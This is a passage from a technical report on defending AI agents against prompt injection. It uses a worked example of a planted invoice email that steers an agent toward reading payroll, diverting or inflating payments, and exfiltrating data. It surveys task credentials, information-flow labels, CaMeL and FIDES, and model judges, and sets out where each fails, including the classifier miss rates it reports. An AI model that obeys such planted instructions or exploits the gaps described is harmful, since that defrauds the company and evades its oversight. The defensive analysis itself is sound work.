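2. The task service adds a restriction and uses the old signature as the key for a new one: sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "folder = invoices").
3. It adds another in the same way: sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "operation = read").
4. The agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and sig₂, but not sig₀ or sig₁.
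5. When the agent requests a file, the storage service repeats the calculation from K and compares the result with sig₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

The general rule is

sig′ = HMAC(sig, restriction)

Suppose a hijacked agent deletes "operation = read" so it can change an invoice. The shortened macaroon would need sig₁ as its signature, but the agent has only sig₂. The storage service computes sig₁, finds that the signatures don't match, and refuses the request.

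The agent can still add restrictions without contacting the storage service, for example before it passes the macaroon to a second agent. Adding them is safe because a request must satisfy every restriction. If the task service has limited a payment to Northwind's account and a hijacked agent adds a restriction limiting it to the attacker's account, no payment can satisfy both. Progent's updates lacked this protection when the first policy left the payee open, and a macaroon that leaves the payee open would have the same weakness.

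A restriction can also require proof from another service, a feature that Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. For example, the payment macaroon could require fresh proof from the supplier register that the account still belongs to Northwind. The proof is itself a macaroon, which can expire within seconds, and the agent has to present both macaroons together.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because checking one requires the secret key, and anyone with that key could also forge one. Dana's request therefore needs separate macaroons for storage, email and payments. A macaroon is also a bearer token unless someone adds a restriction that ties it to a particular program or machine.

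### Dana's request as a set of restrictions

The task service might add these restrictions for the Northwind payment, using the invented account number from earlier:

| Service | Restrictions |
|---|---|
| Storage | Read only; invoices folder; before 10:15 |
| Payments | To account NW-20417; up to £10,000; one payment; before 10:15 |
| Email | To Dana or Northwind's registered address; before 10:15 |

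If the planted email leads the agent to request the payroll file, the storage service rejects the request because the file is not in the invoices folder. The diverted payment fails because the account number is wrong. The payroll upload also fails, but only because the agent has no payroll data. The agent could still upload Northwind's invoice to the attacker's storage account using the attacker's key, as in the Cowork demonstration.

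The inflated payment goes through because £9,400 is below the limit and the account is Northwind's. The task service could also limit the credential to an exact sum, but it needs a reliable source for the figure. If it copies the sum from the inflated invoice, the credential will permit the overpayment. As with ScopeGate's rules, the sum should come from a purchase order and the account number from the supplier register.

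A macaroon alone cannot enforce the "one payment" restriction, because it stays the same after the agent uses it. The payment service has to record that the payment has gone out and refuse a second.

Task credentials also give less protection during the payroll run, because the agent's task requires access to the payroll file. If the agent reads planted text during the run, its credential lets it read the file, so the company has to rely on restrictions on where the agent can send the data.

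### Putting the detail into OAuth tokens

Macaroons have no formal standard, which Madden (2024) lists among the reasons not to use them. Fly.io, a cloud company that uses them, describes them in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* as "more talked about than implemented". Because most companies already use OAuth, much of the current standards work is on making OAuth tokens more specific.

In token exchange, the standard behind on-behalf-of tokens, the task service presents a broad token to an authorisation server, the OAuth component that issues tokens, and asks for a narrower one to use at a particular service. The authorisation server decides how narrow the new token is, whereas a macaroon's chain of signatures prevents its permissions from being widened. *Delegation Without Trust* therefore credits token exchange with recording who delegated to whom, but gives it only partial credit for narrowing.

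OAuth permissions are usually short labels, called scopes, that name a kind of action such as making payments. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a way to ask for something more exact. This is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), published in May 2023. A request for the Northwind payment could look like this:

```
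{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "GBP", "amount": "4200.00" },
  "creditorName": "Northwind",
  "creditorAccount": { "account": "NW-20417" }
}
```

The authorisation server shows these details to the user, obtains consent and attaches the details to the token, and the payment service enforces them. The authorisation server must refuse a request with an unknown type or an invalid field. Engineers still have to write requests with care, because a request grants every combination of the values in its common fields. A request that lists "read" and "write" with "invoices" and "receipts" grants all four combinations, so an agent that should only read invoices and write receipts needs two separate requests.

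Narrowing a token like this is harder than adding a line to a macaroon. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to tell whether one set of details permits more than another, because each service defines its own fields. For example, permission to write may include permission to read on one service but not on another. An authorisation server therefore needs comparison rules for every type of details it handles.

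The types also lack a standard description that a program could look up, as Zehavi (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*. A working-group draft from August 2026, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (2026), addresses this and lets a payment service answer an insufficient token with a list of the details the caller should request. Another IETF draft, from an individual, has the service issue a challenge that describes one operation, which a person may then have to approve. Both drafts would make it easier for an agent, including a hijacked one that has just tried to pay an attacker, to get exactly the permission it lacks.

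### Transaction tokens and payment mandates

A payment request often passes through several of a company's internal programs, and a compromised one could change the payee. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a way to protect the request's details in transit. The program that receives the outside request sends a transaction token service its access token, the permission it wants and any values that need protection. The service returns a signed token that lasts for minutes at most, and each later program checks that same token. If a program changes the account number in the token, the signature check fails. Scheduled jobs such as the payroll run can also get these tokens.

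How much this helps with a hijacked agent depends on when the company creates the token. If the company creates it when Dana's request arrives and takes the account number from the register, the agent can't change the number later. If the company waits until the agent calls the payment service, the token will authorize payment to the attacker's account.

By August 2026, the working group had reached consensus on the transaction token draft and planned to submit it for approval in December. Software support was thin. An implementation report from June, IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), describes one open-source server that issues the tokens. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes extra fields for the agent that performs an action and for the person or system that started it. That proposal is an individual's draft and was due to expire on 23 November 2026 unless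 Raut renewed it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies the same idea to shopping through signed records called mandates. In the original design, a shopper who is present signs a cart mandate for particular goods at a particular price. A shopper who will be away signs an intent mandate that lets the agent buy within limits, such as a maximum price. The signature shows what the shopper agreed to, which would stop an agent from changing the price afterwards, but the shopper could still sign for a price that was already false.

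### What the broker study measured

Large tasks often involve several agents, with a main agent handing parts of the work to sub-agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a formula for what a sub-agent may do when it is subject to two sets of limits. Each set S lists the permitted resources R, actions A and classes of data D, along with combinations of actions X that are forbidden:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

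The sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both sets, and it inherits every prohibition in either. Its permissions therefore cannot expand, however many times agents delegate the work.

Common agent software doesn't limit credentials to one task by default, according to *Delegation Without Trust*, which checked three frameworks and the MCP specification against eight requirements in August 2026. Two of the requirements are that each hand-over can only narrow permissions and that a component outside the model makes the decision. The researchers ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorisation rules. The three frameworks met none of the requirements, so developers have to add these controls themselves, as Mellafe Zuvic also found. MCP did better, mainly because its rules tie each token to one server, but it can't narrow permissions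 when one agent delegates to another. Actual MCP servers may fall short of the specification. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 of them in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication.

The researchers also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that does the job of the task service. It starts from a person's login, which an identity provider confirms. Each time an agent delegates, the broker issues a short-lived token that permits less than the last one and works only for the agent that receives it. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token, records the chain of delegation, and allows or refuses the call.

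The main result comes from 2,000 randomly generated cases in which an attacker controls a sub-agent. The simulated company had 8,100 possible actions, each pairing a tool with a resource. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad token, and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

The ratio is weak evidence about a real company, because the researchers chose both numbers. The tasks they generated needed 1.5 actions on average, and the broker permitted exactly those. If they had simulated a company ten times as large, the result would have looked ten times as good. They acknowledge this and stress instead that the sub-agent's reach depends on the size of its task, not the size of the company. That is an advantage, but it follows from the design as long as the code works. The tests of the code were encouraging. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens,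 withstood 11 attacks on its design, and took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision. These tests did not include a language model, and nobody has yet connected the broker to the frameworks in the audit. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they did not test that product.

They also report that the broker blocks the confused deputy attack, in the broad sense that includes planted instructions. The evidence shows only that the broker stops a hijacked agent from doing anything outside its grant. It doesn't check why the agent makes a call within the grant. Suppose the grant consists of one action, making a payment from the company's bank account. The diverted payment uses the same tool on the same resource, so the grant covers it. A narrower grant that included Northwind's account number would stop the diverted payment but not the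 inflated one. *Bounded Agents* is more cautious about its own proofs, which hold only at the level of action types, and warns that harmful and legitimate actions are more likely to look alike when categories are broad.

### From a request to a scope

In the broker's simulation, the software started with the set of actions each task needed. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (October 2026), which tested narrow credentials against a broad one, also relied on permissions that researchers had written and reviewed for each task. But Dana writes only "pay this month's invoice from Northwind", and something has to turn that into a list of permissions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates the actions a user delegates from the resources the agent may touch while performing them. Dana specifies the action but doesn't mention the invoices folder.

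*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could judge which tools a task needs. A trusted proxy captures the user's request before it reaches the agent and forwards it to the authorisation server. When the agent requests a tool, the server compares the tool's name and description with the user's original request. Text planted in an email can't influence this decision, because the server's model never receives the email.

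They tried two methods. The first asks a model to describe the ideal tool for the task, then uses a numerical measure of similarity to find the real tool closest to that description. On tasks that needed one tool, it almost never approved a wrong one but rejected 45% of the right ones. The second simply asks the model, GPT-4o, whether the requested tool suits the task. It produced these results on the researchers' own test set, which they built from real MCP servers:

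| Tools the task needs | Needed tools that it approved | Approved tools that the task needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 57% | 81% |

The errors compound because an agent usually needs all its tools to finish a task. If each of three needed tools has a 57% chance of approval and the errors are independent, the agent gets all three only 19% of the time (0.57³ ≈ 0.19). The measured result was similar, with a false negative rate of 0.78 for three-tool tasks. The matcher also approved tools the agent did not need, which made up about a fifth of its approvals for these tasks.

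These figures probably overstate the problem for current models, as GPT-4o dates from 2024. The wording of the tasks also affected the results. On a public dataset whose tasks often read like lists of steps, the same method approved 86% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks. But the researchers picked the wrong tools at random, and a real attacker would choose one that sounded relevant. Even a perfect matcher would allow the diverted payment, because it approves the payment tool without checking the account number.

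### Working out the exact call

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, try to derive the values as well. They argue that rich authorisation requests and macaroons are both limited because someone must know each value when issuing the credential. Their example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, where nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance.

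In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the request, and each service involved receives a copy. Chase's own language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary code then extracts the part of the program that determines the payment, which the researchers call a natural-language slice:

```
Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID) / 4)
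```

When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns the number in a signed "envelope" that also records which query produced it. The agent passes the envelope to Chase. If the signed balance is $400, Chase accepts only a $100 payment to Citi. A hijacked agent can't forge Citi's signature, so it can't make a larger payment look correct. If a call doesn't match the slice, Chase asks the user about that payment.

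The payment service could use the same method for Dana's request, provided that the supplier register and the purchase order system also signed their answers. A suitable slice might be:

```
Payments.pay(Register.getAccount("Northwind"),
             Orders.getTotal("Northwind", "this month"))
```

This would block the diverted payment without Dana having to know the account number. It would also block the inflated payment as long as the purchase order was correct.

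Dana's actual request doesn't produce this slice, however, because it refers to an invoice. Whenever a value depends on a model reading a document, PAuth inserts a placeholder that no value can match, so the payment service would stop and ask Dana. The agent can avoid this interruption by reading the invoice first and rewriting the request with the sum and account number filled in and highlighted. If the invoice comes from the attacker, the protection then depends on Dana noticing the wrong number before signing.

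Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a payee or skipping a condition. When the requests included every necessary detail, PAuth allowed all 100 tasks and referred all 634 wrong calls to the user for a decision. With the requests' original wording, it still referred every wrong call, but only 71 tasks ran without a question to the user. Translating a request cost between $0.002 and $0.038, depending on the model.

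The perfect score therefore applies to requests that someone had already made precise, and a company should expect more questions than the test produced. Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will mostly cause needless questions, because a faulty slice is unlikely to match an attacker's chosen account by chance. This argument is convincing for a wrong account number but less so for a missing condition. If a user asks the agent to buy something only if it costs under $80 and the model leaves out the limit, the slice permits a more expensive purchase. In the tests described earlier, models that drafted access rules often left out such conditions, although those tasks were different.

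PAuth also requires every service to run a language model and to see the full text of the request. A bank would learn why Dana's company was making a payment, as well as the amount and the payee.

### Too tight to finish, too loose to protect

Any method of choosing a scope can withhold a permission the task needs or grant one it doesn't need. Withholding is a bigger problem on long tasks, which tend to need more permissions. If a system correctly grants each needed permission 99% of the time, an agent that needs ten of them gets them all about 90% of the time. At 95%, this falls to about 60%. Progent had the same problem on AgentDyn's long tasks, where it blocked most of the legitimate work.

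An agent that lacks a permission can request it partway through the task. By then it may have read the planted email, so the company can't rely on the agent's explanation of why the task needs the permission. The task service can check the new request against Dana's original one or ask Dana to confirm it. If the service grants every request, the narrow credential no longer protects anything.

A company can reduce the number of these requests by limiting which resources the agent may access instead of trying to list every action. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, favour this approach, with rules such as letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets. They treat delegation as a contract with conditions, such as the agent being inside the company's network, that the system checks at each request. They object to ordinary tokens because a token's contents stay fixed after it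 is issued, even if circumstances change. Their rules apply on top of the company's existing permissions, so delegation can't give an agent access that those permissions don't allow.

Dana's contract might let the agent pay registered suppliers during office hours. If Northwind changed banks and finance staff updated the register during the task, the agent could still pay it. But a hijacked agent could also pay a different registered supplier, which the macaroon for Northwind's account would prevent. A contract becomes more like the standing role that task credentials were supposed to replace as it covers more situations.

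Training may help models choose tighter limits for the sub-agents they direct. In a case study from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent assessing a disputed land boundary gave separate jobs to an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. After training, it gave each one a narrower set of tools and files than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. A single case doesn't establish how often this works. A hijacked main agent could also deliberately choose broad limits, so its own credential still has to cap what it can pass on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CAPMAS, a system that uses a semantic match to choose the scope and macaroons to keep it from growing.

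The company doesn't have to be equally strict about every permission. It could let the agent read any invoice from the past year but pay only the payee's exact account. The agent would then be refused less often when Northwind's bill refers to an earlier invoice. But a hijacked agent could read a year of invoices, and the company would have to decide whether that exposure was acceptable.

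## Tracking where instructions and data came from

When the accounts agent submits a supplier payment, the payment service can check that Dana started the task and that the agent's credential permits the payment. It can't determine where the account number came from, because the digits are the same whether the agent found them in the supplier register or in a stranger's email. Information flow control, a technique from the 1970s, tracks this by labeling every piece of data with its origin and permitted readers. An enforcement point checks the labels before a call runs.

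Such labels supply the provenance graph. Surapani and colleagues want a system to check this graph at each tool call, along with the delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom. Labels can't replace the delegation graph. Suppose Sam from marketing asks the agent to pay Northwind. The request comes from a logged-in employee and the account number comes from the register, so every label shows a trusted source, but Sam has no authority over the company's money.

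### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. One part is trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. The other is the set of people who may read it. The accounts agent's data might have these labels:

| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier register | Trusted | Dana, the payroll manager |
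| Northwind's invoice | Untrusted | Dana, Northwind |
| Payroll file | Trusted | Dana, the payroll manager |

When a program computes a new value from two others, the new value takes the more restrictive label in each part:

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t, R₁ ∩ R₂), where t is trusted only if t₁ and t₂ are both trusted

A note that combines the invoice with the payroll file is therefore untrusted, and only Dana may read it. A company can then write one check for payments and one for uploads:

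```
pay(account, amount):
    allow only if the decision to pay, the account
    and the amount are all trusted

upload(data, destination):
    allow only if everyone who can read the destination
    is a permitted reader of the data
```

Planted text can still determine what the agent does under the upload check, as Costa and colleagues point out, but the check limits which data can escape as a result. The payment check targets the planted text itself. Siu and colleagues treat the two protections as separate security properties, data isolation and source authorization.

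Language models make labels harder to use. Nobody can reliably trace which sentence in a model's context led it to write a particular call, so the safe assumption is that every sentence contributed. The model's output then takes the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the accounts agent has read one email from outside, every call it writes is labelled untrusted, and the payment check blocks them all. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known designs, avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls.

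### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to split an agent between two models, one that has tools but never sees untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design in detail. Dana's request would go through it like this:

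1. The planning model reads Dana's request and the descriptions of the tools. It sees no emails. From these it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches Northwind's email and stores it in a variable, with a label for its sources and permitted readers.
3. The second model reads the email and extracts the account number and the sum in a fixed format.
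4. The interpreter stores both values with labels that show they came from the email.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy for the payment tool. The policy is a small function that examines the call and its labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

The program might be:

```
email = find_email(sender="Northwind", subject="invoice")
bill  = reading_model("Extract the account and the sum", email)
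pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.sum)
```

If the email contains a planted instruction to open the payroll file, it may mislead the reading model, but that model can only return values, and the planning model has already finished. At worst, the planted text can put a false value in `bill`.

With the two checks from above as policies, the four misuses come out as follows:

| Misuse | Result | Reason | Legitimate counterpart |
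|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll read | Never happens | The program has no line that opens the file | The month-end read goes ahead |
| Diverted payment | Refused | The account number came from an email | Northwind's real new account is refused too, if it came from an email |
| Payroll upload | Refused | The attacker is not a permitted reader | A copy to the company's own storage goes ahead |
| Inflated payment | Refused | The sum came from an email | The honest £4,200 payment is refused too |

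Making the agent commit to a program before it reads the email stops the payroll read. Labels alone would not have stopped it, because neither check applies when the file is trusted and opening it sends nothing to anyone. Committing first also protects the month-end payroll run, where a task credential has to cover the payroll file. Planted text that the agent reads during the run can't add an upload to the program.

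The upload check blocks some leaks that a network proxy misses. It blocks an email of the payroll file to the attacker from the company's own mailbox, because the recipient is not a permitted reader. Scrambling the file first doesn't get around the check, since the scrambled version inherits the original's label. But the check works only if the interpreter has a record of who can read each destination. If an upload tool reports only a host name, and not the receiving account, the interpreter can't determine whether the recipient is permitted to read the file.

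CaMeL's programs can contain branches, and untrusted data may decide which branch runs. This is harmless if there are only a few branches and their actions are mild. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe a case where the planning model was told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever had written the file could choose any tool. An attack succeeded this way when the policy checks were off.

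Garby and colleagues also found flaws in how CaMeL tracks labels. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. Suppose a program sets `rich` to "yes" and then changes it to "no" unless a secret bank balance is high. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so `rich` keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Outsiders don't write CaMeL's programs, so an attacker could exploit this only if a program happened to contain such a pattern. Still, the labels guarantee less than they appear to. Garby and colleagues built their own system, LLMbda, on an interpreter whose secrecy properties they proved by computer.

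### FIDES: hide only what would do harm

CaMeL suits requests that a model can turn into a program in advance. A model can't do this for "Deal with whatever suppliers ask for today", because the right steps depend on what the suppliers' emails contain. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses a tool call, sees the result and then chooses the next call.

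After each tool call, FIDES compares the result's label with the label of everything the planning model has seen so far. If the result's label is no more restrictive, the model sees the result. Otherwise, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass that variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have an isolated model answer a question about them.

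The agent can also open the variable. Its context is then untrusted, and the payment check blocks any payment it attempts. FIDES therefore lets the agent read an email and change its plans, but restricts the calls it can make afterward, whereas CaMeL never shows the planning model such a result.

FIDES can let an agent learn something from a hidden value by restricting the isolated model's answer to "yes" or "no" and including that restriction in the label. A company might let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer to "does this email contain an invoice?" but not on free text from the same email. An attacker can flip the answer but can't use it to carry an instruction or an account number.

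CaMeL has a separate policy for each tool, which can express a rule such as "the account must come from the register", while FIDES has a few general policies that compare labels. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that CaMeL's security therefore depends on somebody writing every policy correctly. To protect secrets, FIDES tracks data that passes directly into a call, but it deliberately does not track what an observer could infer from the order of the calls. Costa and colleagues judged that blocking such inferences would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

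### What the AgentDojo tests measured

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from AgentDojo, which Progent's developers also used. Its 97 user tasks come in four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. Testers count the tasks completed and the attacks that succeed. Costa and colleagues reported these completion rates in 2025, using GPT-4o and no attacks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
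|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

When the testers added attacks, 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with the checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude results that Costa and colleagues thought AgentDojo had scored incorrectly. FIDES recovered some of the lost work with a better model, OpenAI's o1, completing 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

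The zero calls for caution because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the collection used it, which no company could know in advance. Their test policies also did not check the tools' arguments, so a hidden account number could have passed from an email into a payment, as long as the model had decided to pay before it saw anything untrusted. The strict payment check above would catch that, but these tests did not use it.

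In 2026, Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With its policies off, it completed 66.7% of them using GPT-5.2 and 70.8% using MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. The margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way, but a drop of this size on both models is unlikely to be due to chance.

The policies' benefit looks small on this test. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without them, and none succeeded in 588 runs with them. Planning before reading had already defeated nearly all the attacks. Garby and colleagues explain that this is because, in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a call that the agent's program would never contain. But a fixed program does nothing against a different sort of attack, in which an invoice has a false account number and no planted instruction.

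AgentDojo's standard attacks are also out of date. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that they succeeded less than 10% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro. *AutoDojo* generates new attacks instead, and these succeeded more often when users left more to the agent. On banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the action open and 13.9% when the user had specified everything. Dana's request is somewhere in between, since it names the payee but leaves the agent to find the account and the sum.

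### Honest work that depends on untrusted data

The strict payment check rejects both the inflated £9,400 and the correct £4,200 because both figures came from email. A label records only where a figure came from, so the check can't use it to distinguish a correct figure from a false one.

The main objection to information flow control for agents is that legitimate tasks can require acting on data from outsiders, such as paying an invoice, booking the hotel a client suggests or answering a customer's question. Girrens and Wang measured the effect of label checks in their own system, SPA, which plans once and checks labels through the whole plan. Turning the checks on cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but it also cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%. They attribute the loss mainly to legitimate plans that passed outside data into actions requiring trusted data. Garby and colleagues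 quote the developers of another system as saying that many of these tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

One solution is to take the payment details from trusted records. As in the PAuth example, the planning model can write a program that takes the account from the supplier register and the sum from a purchase order. The honest payment then goes through and both payment frauds fail. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT could steer a planning model toward such programs. It checks each program before it runs, and one of its sample rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. When a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the failing path to the planning model and asks for a new version. An attacker cannot influence the rewrite because the agent has not read anything yet. However, the trusted records must exist, and a plumber's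 one-off bill may have no purchase order.

A company can also declare an exception. LLMbda's `endorse` command marks an untrusted value as trusted at a point in the program that an auditor can find. Garby and colleagues let the planning model write these exceptions into its programs before it saw any outside data. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, about twice CaMeL's rate with policies on. Without `endorse`, the completion rates of two other models fell by 10 to 13 percentage points.

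Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on this agent succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to read a text file and make a payment as it instructed, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's evaluation also ran into this case and classed it as outside the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. That exclusion seems hard to avoid, because the user did ask the agent to obey the file, and only knowledge of what the file should say would expose the fraud.

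The inflated payment is close to that case. If the company declares that sums on Northwind's invoices count as trusted, the agent can pay either £4,200 or £9,400. The exception is still better than dropping the check, because it can cover the sum but not the account number. Any overpayment then goes to the real Northwind, and the company can ask for it back.

The remaining reply is to ask Dana about a single piece of data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds this to FIDES in a system called Prudentia. In the paper's example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items. An agent that asks before each action interrupts the user ten times, while Prudentia can ask once whether to trust the email and then carry out all ten. For the invoice, a narrower question, such as whether £4,200 is the right sum, would be safer, because trusting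 the whole email would also mean trusting any hidden instruction.

Many working agents already ask a person to approve every action with real consequences. Kolluri and colleagues think critics should compare these systems with those agents and count how many approvals the labels save. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every such action could finish 24.3% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across all completed tasks), though it completed slightly fewer tasks. The study assumes that people approve legitimate actions and stop harmful ones, and doesn't test whether they would notice, for example, a wrong account number.

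### Where labels get lost

A label protects data only while a program keeps it attached. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed how one agent can strip off the label by talking to another. The researchers ran three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

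The coordinator correctly handled the summary as untrusted data. It then pasted the summary into an instruction for the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planning model processed the whole text as a trusted request. The model then added a line to its program that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this flaw by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for values from untrusted sources. The receiving planner can't read the second channel. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with the two channels. The last two figures differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so the flaw rarely mattered on this benchmark, but a company whose payments agent passes invoices to a sub-agent would give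 attackers an ongoing opportunity to exploit it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was smaller for stronger models.

Data can also lose its label between requests. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent's memory stores only the text, an attacker's account number looks like the agent's own notes on Tuesday. SPA stores the label with the value and shows the planning model only a description of what is in memory. In a test with tasks spread over several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. The label is also lost if the agent copies an account number from an email into a supplier register that doesn't keep labels.

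Companies can now get some of this tracking ready-made. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content for trust and secrecy, carries the labels through tool calls and, according to Microsoft, enforces policies before a sensitive tool runs. Customers still have to decide which sources to trust.

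These systems also use more tokens than defences that rely on the model to resist attacks, as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge. They do not necessarily take many more steps, however. On a set of browser tasks, Prudentia averaged between 5.6 and 8.5 steps, depending on the website and the model, which was about the same as an ordinary agent. CaMeLoT saves tokens by rejecting a bad program before the agent runs it.

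## Asking a person or a second model whether an action fits the request

Labels can show that a bill for £9,400 came from an email, but not whether Northwind is owed the money. Some designs therefore send the user's request and the agent's proposed action to a judge, either a person or a second language model. The judge considers whether the action fits the request, then allows it, refuses it or asks for more information. A judge can refuse a harmful action that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also be wrong, often because it lacks a fact it needs.

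### What a model judge reads

Chrome, Google's web browser, includes an agent that can click and type on websites for its user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads web pages and proposes the agent's next action, so a hostile page can mislead it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, so text on a page can't reach it directly. Parker writes that the critic has less context but also a simpler job. If the critic vetoes the action, the planning model gets feedback and can try something else, or return control to the user after repeated failures.

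Anthropic uses a similar judge in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of those calls, because planted text usually arrives in them, and the agent's own explanations, because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post passwords to an outside address. The classifier never reads the file, but it can see that the user did not ask for the upload.

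Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, it can't check where a value came from. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because, in its tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Removing the user's messages made it block actions that users had plainly asked for.

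A judge like this would know that Dana asked the accounts agent to pay this month's invoice from Northwind, and it would see each proposed call. Its likely decisions follow from that:

| Misuse | What the judge can compare | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll read | Dana asked about an invoice, and the call opens the payroll file | Refuse |
| Diverted payment | Dana named Northwind but no account number | Allow |
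| Payroll upload | Dana asked for a payment, and the call uploads a file | Refuse |
| Inflated payment | Dana named no sum | Allow |

At month end the request would be to prepare the payroll, so the judge could allow the agent to open the same file. But the judge can only review calls that are sent to it, and Claude Code's classifier would never receive the payroll read because Anthropic lets calls that only read files go ahead without review.

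### How many alarms would be false

Google's description of the critic gives no error rates, but Anthropic published some for its classifier in March 2026. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Because the 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

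Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are misuses, and the classifier performs as it did on the employees' calls and the 52 real cases:

| | Actions | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 40 | 9,950 |
| Misuse | 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

The classifier raises about 48 alarms, and 40 of them, or 83%, are false. Using the 5.7% miss rate instead hardly changes this, at 81%. In general, if b is the share of actions that are misuses, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate, then

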